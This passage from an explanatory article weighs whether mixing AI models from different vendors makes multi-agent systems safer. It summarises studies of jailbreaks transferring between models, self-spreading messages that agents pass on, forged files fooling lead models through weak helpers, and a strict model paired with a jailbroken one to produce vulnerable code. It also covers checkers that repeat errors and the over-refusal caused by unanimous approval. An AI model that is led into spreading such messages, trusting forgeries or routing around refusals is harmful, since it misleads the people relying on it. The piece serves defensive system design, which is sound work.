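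The search for attacks was not exhaustive, so the true counts could be lower. It also needed access to the models' parameters, which outsiders don't have for closed models. Even so, the experiment supports the view that different vendors' models have some separate weaknesses, but fewer than you would expect from the number of models.

### Many agents on different models

Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave a code branch exactly the same name. Anthropic warns that when one agent makes a bad decision, many others are therefore likely to make it too. Its tests used only Claude models, and it expects real-world agents to vary more.

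Mixing models might also slow attacks that spread from agent to agent. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested such an attack on populations of 30 agents, each population running on a single model. The attack reached 90–100% of agents on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 77–97% on Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6, and 60–80% on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. These results don't show what would happen in a mixed population.

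*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied messages that persuade an agent to adopt an idea or perform an action and then pass the message on. Messages developed on Claude Haiku 4.5 usually worked on Google's Gemini 3 Flash too, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku. Models from the same vendor differed widely, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune and Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant.

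The study also finds that a message tends to spread exponentially when each infected agent meets more than roughly 1/p others, where p is the probability that a contact passes the message on. If p is 0.5, the threshold is two contacts. Running half the agents on an immune model would lower the average probability to 0.25 and raise the threshold to four.

In that example, the immune model provides the protection, not the variety of models. A population running only the immune model would be safer, at least until someone found a message that worked on it. Papadopoulos and colleagues expected that a more varied population would make it harder for a message to keep its original content over many contacts, but they did not test such a population.

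The closest test of a mixed group of models looked at false claims, not jailbreaks. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports a spread of 1.08 in a mixed group, where a value above 1 means that errors tend to multiply. A system that adjusted how much agents trusted one another reduced the spread to 0.81 and the hallucination rate from 11.8% to 7.2%. The same system also helped groups built from a single model family, and the paper attributes the improvement more to the system than to the variety of models.

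### When the attacker needs only one model

Companies often add a second vendor's model as a fallback, which is useful for keeping a service running. When Anthropic turned off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, customers with a second supplier could send their requests elsewhere. But a system that resends refused requests to another vendor's model gives an attacker another chance. A company can avoid much of this risk by switching models during an outage but not after a refusal.

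An attacker who can reach several models can also combine them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment with Claude 3 Opus, which had strict refusals, and a jailbroken copy of Meta's weaker Llama 2 70B. Each model alone produced deliberately vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, while the combination did so 43% of the time. Even if their separate successes never overlapped, trying each model separately would have worked less than 6% of the time. The chance that at least one model fails on its own can therefore understate the danger.

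A system can create a similar problem by delegating work. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, gave AI agents questions about 180 fictional facts and a set of files to search. The files included forged records supporting a wrong answer. In one test, the lead models never accepted the forged answer when they read the files themselves, in 540 attempts. The results changed when they had to rely on a helper:

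| Lead model | Helper | Forged answers accepted, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 148 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 118 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 97 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 |

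Wang and Mannby blame the helper's weakness, which fits the results. GPT-5.5 did badly with a weak helper from its own developer, so mixing vendors was not the main problem. The table has no pair of equally strong models from different developers.

The paper's title is slightly too strong. In a test of Anthropic's Claude Code, the helper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 136 forged answers when it worked alone. The lead model, Claude Opus 5, accepted 75 when it relied on Haiku, so it still provided some protection. The attack also used forged evidence instead of a jailbreak, so the numbers don't measure how often a forbidden request would succeed.

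*Latent-in-the-Middle* (2026) tested jailbreaks on three pairs of small open-weight models, with the two models in each pair coming from different families. The first model passes its internal numbers to the second instead of text, and a trained component translates between them. The researchers tested two versions of this component for each pair.

Even without a jailbreak, the handover significantly increased the success rate of harmful requests in four of the six set-ups, by up to 32.9 percentage points. In one set-up, it raised the success rate of a role-play jailbreak from 14.5% to 87.4%. When the first model had lost its safety training, success rates on one set of requests rose in all six set-ups, by 12.1 to 77.3 points. In two set-ups, neither the handover alone nor an unsafe first model changed the success rate on another set of requests. Most commercial systems exchange text, so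 these figures show the risk of one kind of connection rather than of all mixed systems.

How the agents are arranged can matter as much as which models they use. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) found attack success up to 3.8 times higher in some arrangements, and no arrangement was safest on every test. Attacks succeeded partly because specialist agents saw only their own piece of a harmful task, and the agent dividing up the work did not check whether the whole task was safe.

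### Votes and unanimous approval

Having several models decide together offers the clearest security benefit, because an attacker has to fool several of them with the same input. This suits yes-or-no choices, such as whether to approve a payment.

Using models from several developers limits the damage only if their weaknesses differ, and some do. Wang and Mannby compared how 18 models responded to a forged document and to another agent's unsupported claim. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its correct answer in 100% of the tests with the document and 0% of those with the claim. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 9% and 43%. If an attacker had to fool both models in the same test, the success rate could be at most 9% with the document and 0% with the claim. If fooling either model was enough, the rate would be 100% with the document and at least 43% with the claim.

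*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that one hostile prompt could affect every agent built on the same model, and that their agreement would then be mistaken for evidence that their answer was right. Using models from several vendors reduces this risk only for attacks that don't transfer between them.

Discussion before a vote can further reduce the models' independence. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents write code, assess job applicants and review scientific papers over five rounds. In most groups, the variance between the agents' scores fell by about half or more as the agents saw one another's views. When the researchers biased one agent in a hiring panel for two rounds, the bias spread to the other agents and persisted after the researchers removed its cause. This also happened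 in panels with a different model in every role.

In the coding tests, mixed groups still approved code with certain kinds of security flaw, and several of these flaws were common to different model families. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that mixing models brought no noticeable benefit. Their experiments covered bias and coding errors, not jailbreaks, and the agents influenced one another between rounds. Collecting each model's vote privately would avoid that influence, but the models could still miss the same problems.

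Requiring unanimous approval also means that any one model can block a harmless request. If each of three models independently refuses 5% of harmless requests, the system refuses 14.3% of them. With a majority vote, it would refuse only 0.7% but let through more attacks. Running every request through three models also roughly triples the computing bill.

### One vendor's model checking another's

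Some evidence supports choosing a checker from a different developer. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider or family. It gave undeserved credit when both models had chosen the same wrong answer. A checker from another developer should have somewhat less of this bias, but it can still approve errors it would have made itself.

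A checking model's access to the original source may matter more than which developer made the model. In another experiment, Wang and Mannby had five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google summarise the work of an agent that an attacker had already fooled. When the models could see only the agent's report, they repeated its error in 751 of 757 cases. When the researchers also supplied the original source, the models made no errors in 780 cases.

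This test used models that combine reports rather than dedicated safety checkers, but a checker that sees only a summary has the same problem, because it can judge whether the summary looks plausible but can't compare it with the evidence. Giving the checker the original material also lets an attacker target the checker through that material, so the checker must be able to treat it as untrusted.

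Developers also need to test the complete system. Attacking the worker and the checker separately and multiplying their failure rates can underestimate the risk, because a real attacker can keep adjusting an attack until it gets past both. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* compared such estimates with the results of attacks on complete combinations of defences around one model. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, the estimated failure rate was too low.

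### The weakest supplier

The worked example assumes equally resistant models, which is rarely true. Cisco's success rates for long attacks, for example, ranged from 7.9% to 88.3% across 15 closed models. Suppose instead that a company's three models fail to 5%, 20% and 80% of attacks, independently:

| Design | Chance of failure, or share of agents lost |
|---|---|
| Use only the strongest model | 5% |
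| Separate agents, a third on each model | 35% on average |
| Fallback | 84.8% |
| Majority vote | 19.4% |
| Unanimous approval | 0.8% |

Only unanimous approval does better than using the strongest model alone. The majority vote does worse because two weaker models can outvote the strongest. The chance that all the models fail can't be higher than the strongest model's failure rate, and the chance that at least one fails can't be lower than the weakest model's failure rate, however correlated their failures are.

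If one vendor's agents are easier to jailbreak, an attacker can look for those instead of choosing agents at random, and the 35% average then understates the danger. The most valuable targets are weak agents with access to important files or accounts, so the company should give its most sensitive work to its most resistant model.

Each additional vendor also means another set of fixes to track. A system that falls back from one vendor's model to another's is safe from a reported jailbreak only after all three vendors have blocked it, but if all three models must approve a request, one vendor's fix is enough. Vendors may also learn of the jailbreak weeks apart, as in the 2025 CERT/CC case.

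Vendors' safeguards also differ. One vendor may have a strong classifier for weapons but not for scams, while another may rely mainly on the model's own refusals. The same model can have different protection on different platforms, as GPT-4o did on Azure and on OpenAI's API. A company that mixes suppliers therefore has to check which protections apply to each model on each platform it uses.

### Adding a different kind of defence

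A company could instead keep its best model and add a defence that works differently, such as a classifier. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested seven defences around Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model with weak safety training. With no defence, 74% of attack attempts succeeded, compared with 3% when a classifier checked both requests and answers. One of the other six defences reduced the rate to 65%, and the rest made no clear difference.

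A classifier that missed 4% of the attacks that would defeat the model, roughly the ratio in that test, would cut the failure rate in the worked example from 20% to 0.8%. Requiring unanimous approval from three models with independent failures gives the same rate. A classifier that missed a quarter of those attacks would leave a 5% failure rate, about half the 10.1% for three models with some shared weaknesses. The company would also avoid adding two suppliers.

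The classifier's advantage depends on the attack, however. A different method got past the same classifier and succeeded in 19% of attempts, even though the researchers had searched only about a thirtieth as much with it. A classifier may also cover only a few subjects, as Anthropic's weapons classifiers do.

Adding every available defence is not a good solution either, because all seven together refused 83% of harmless test requests. The rate predicted from measuring each defence separately was 60%.

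Simpler measures can help when the danger comes from other agents or untrusted files. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune to their self-spreading messages, even when they tried to develop new ones to overcome the warning. In a small test of Claude Code, Wang and Mannby reduced accepted forgeries from 15 out of 40 to one by saying that the files might be unreliable. Neither measure required another vendor's model, but the tests didn't cover ordinary jailbreaks.

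A company can also use several models behind one classifier. An input that gets past the classifier then reaches every model, but it must also defeat a model's own safety training for the attack to work.
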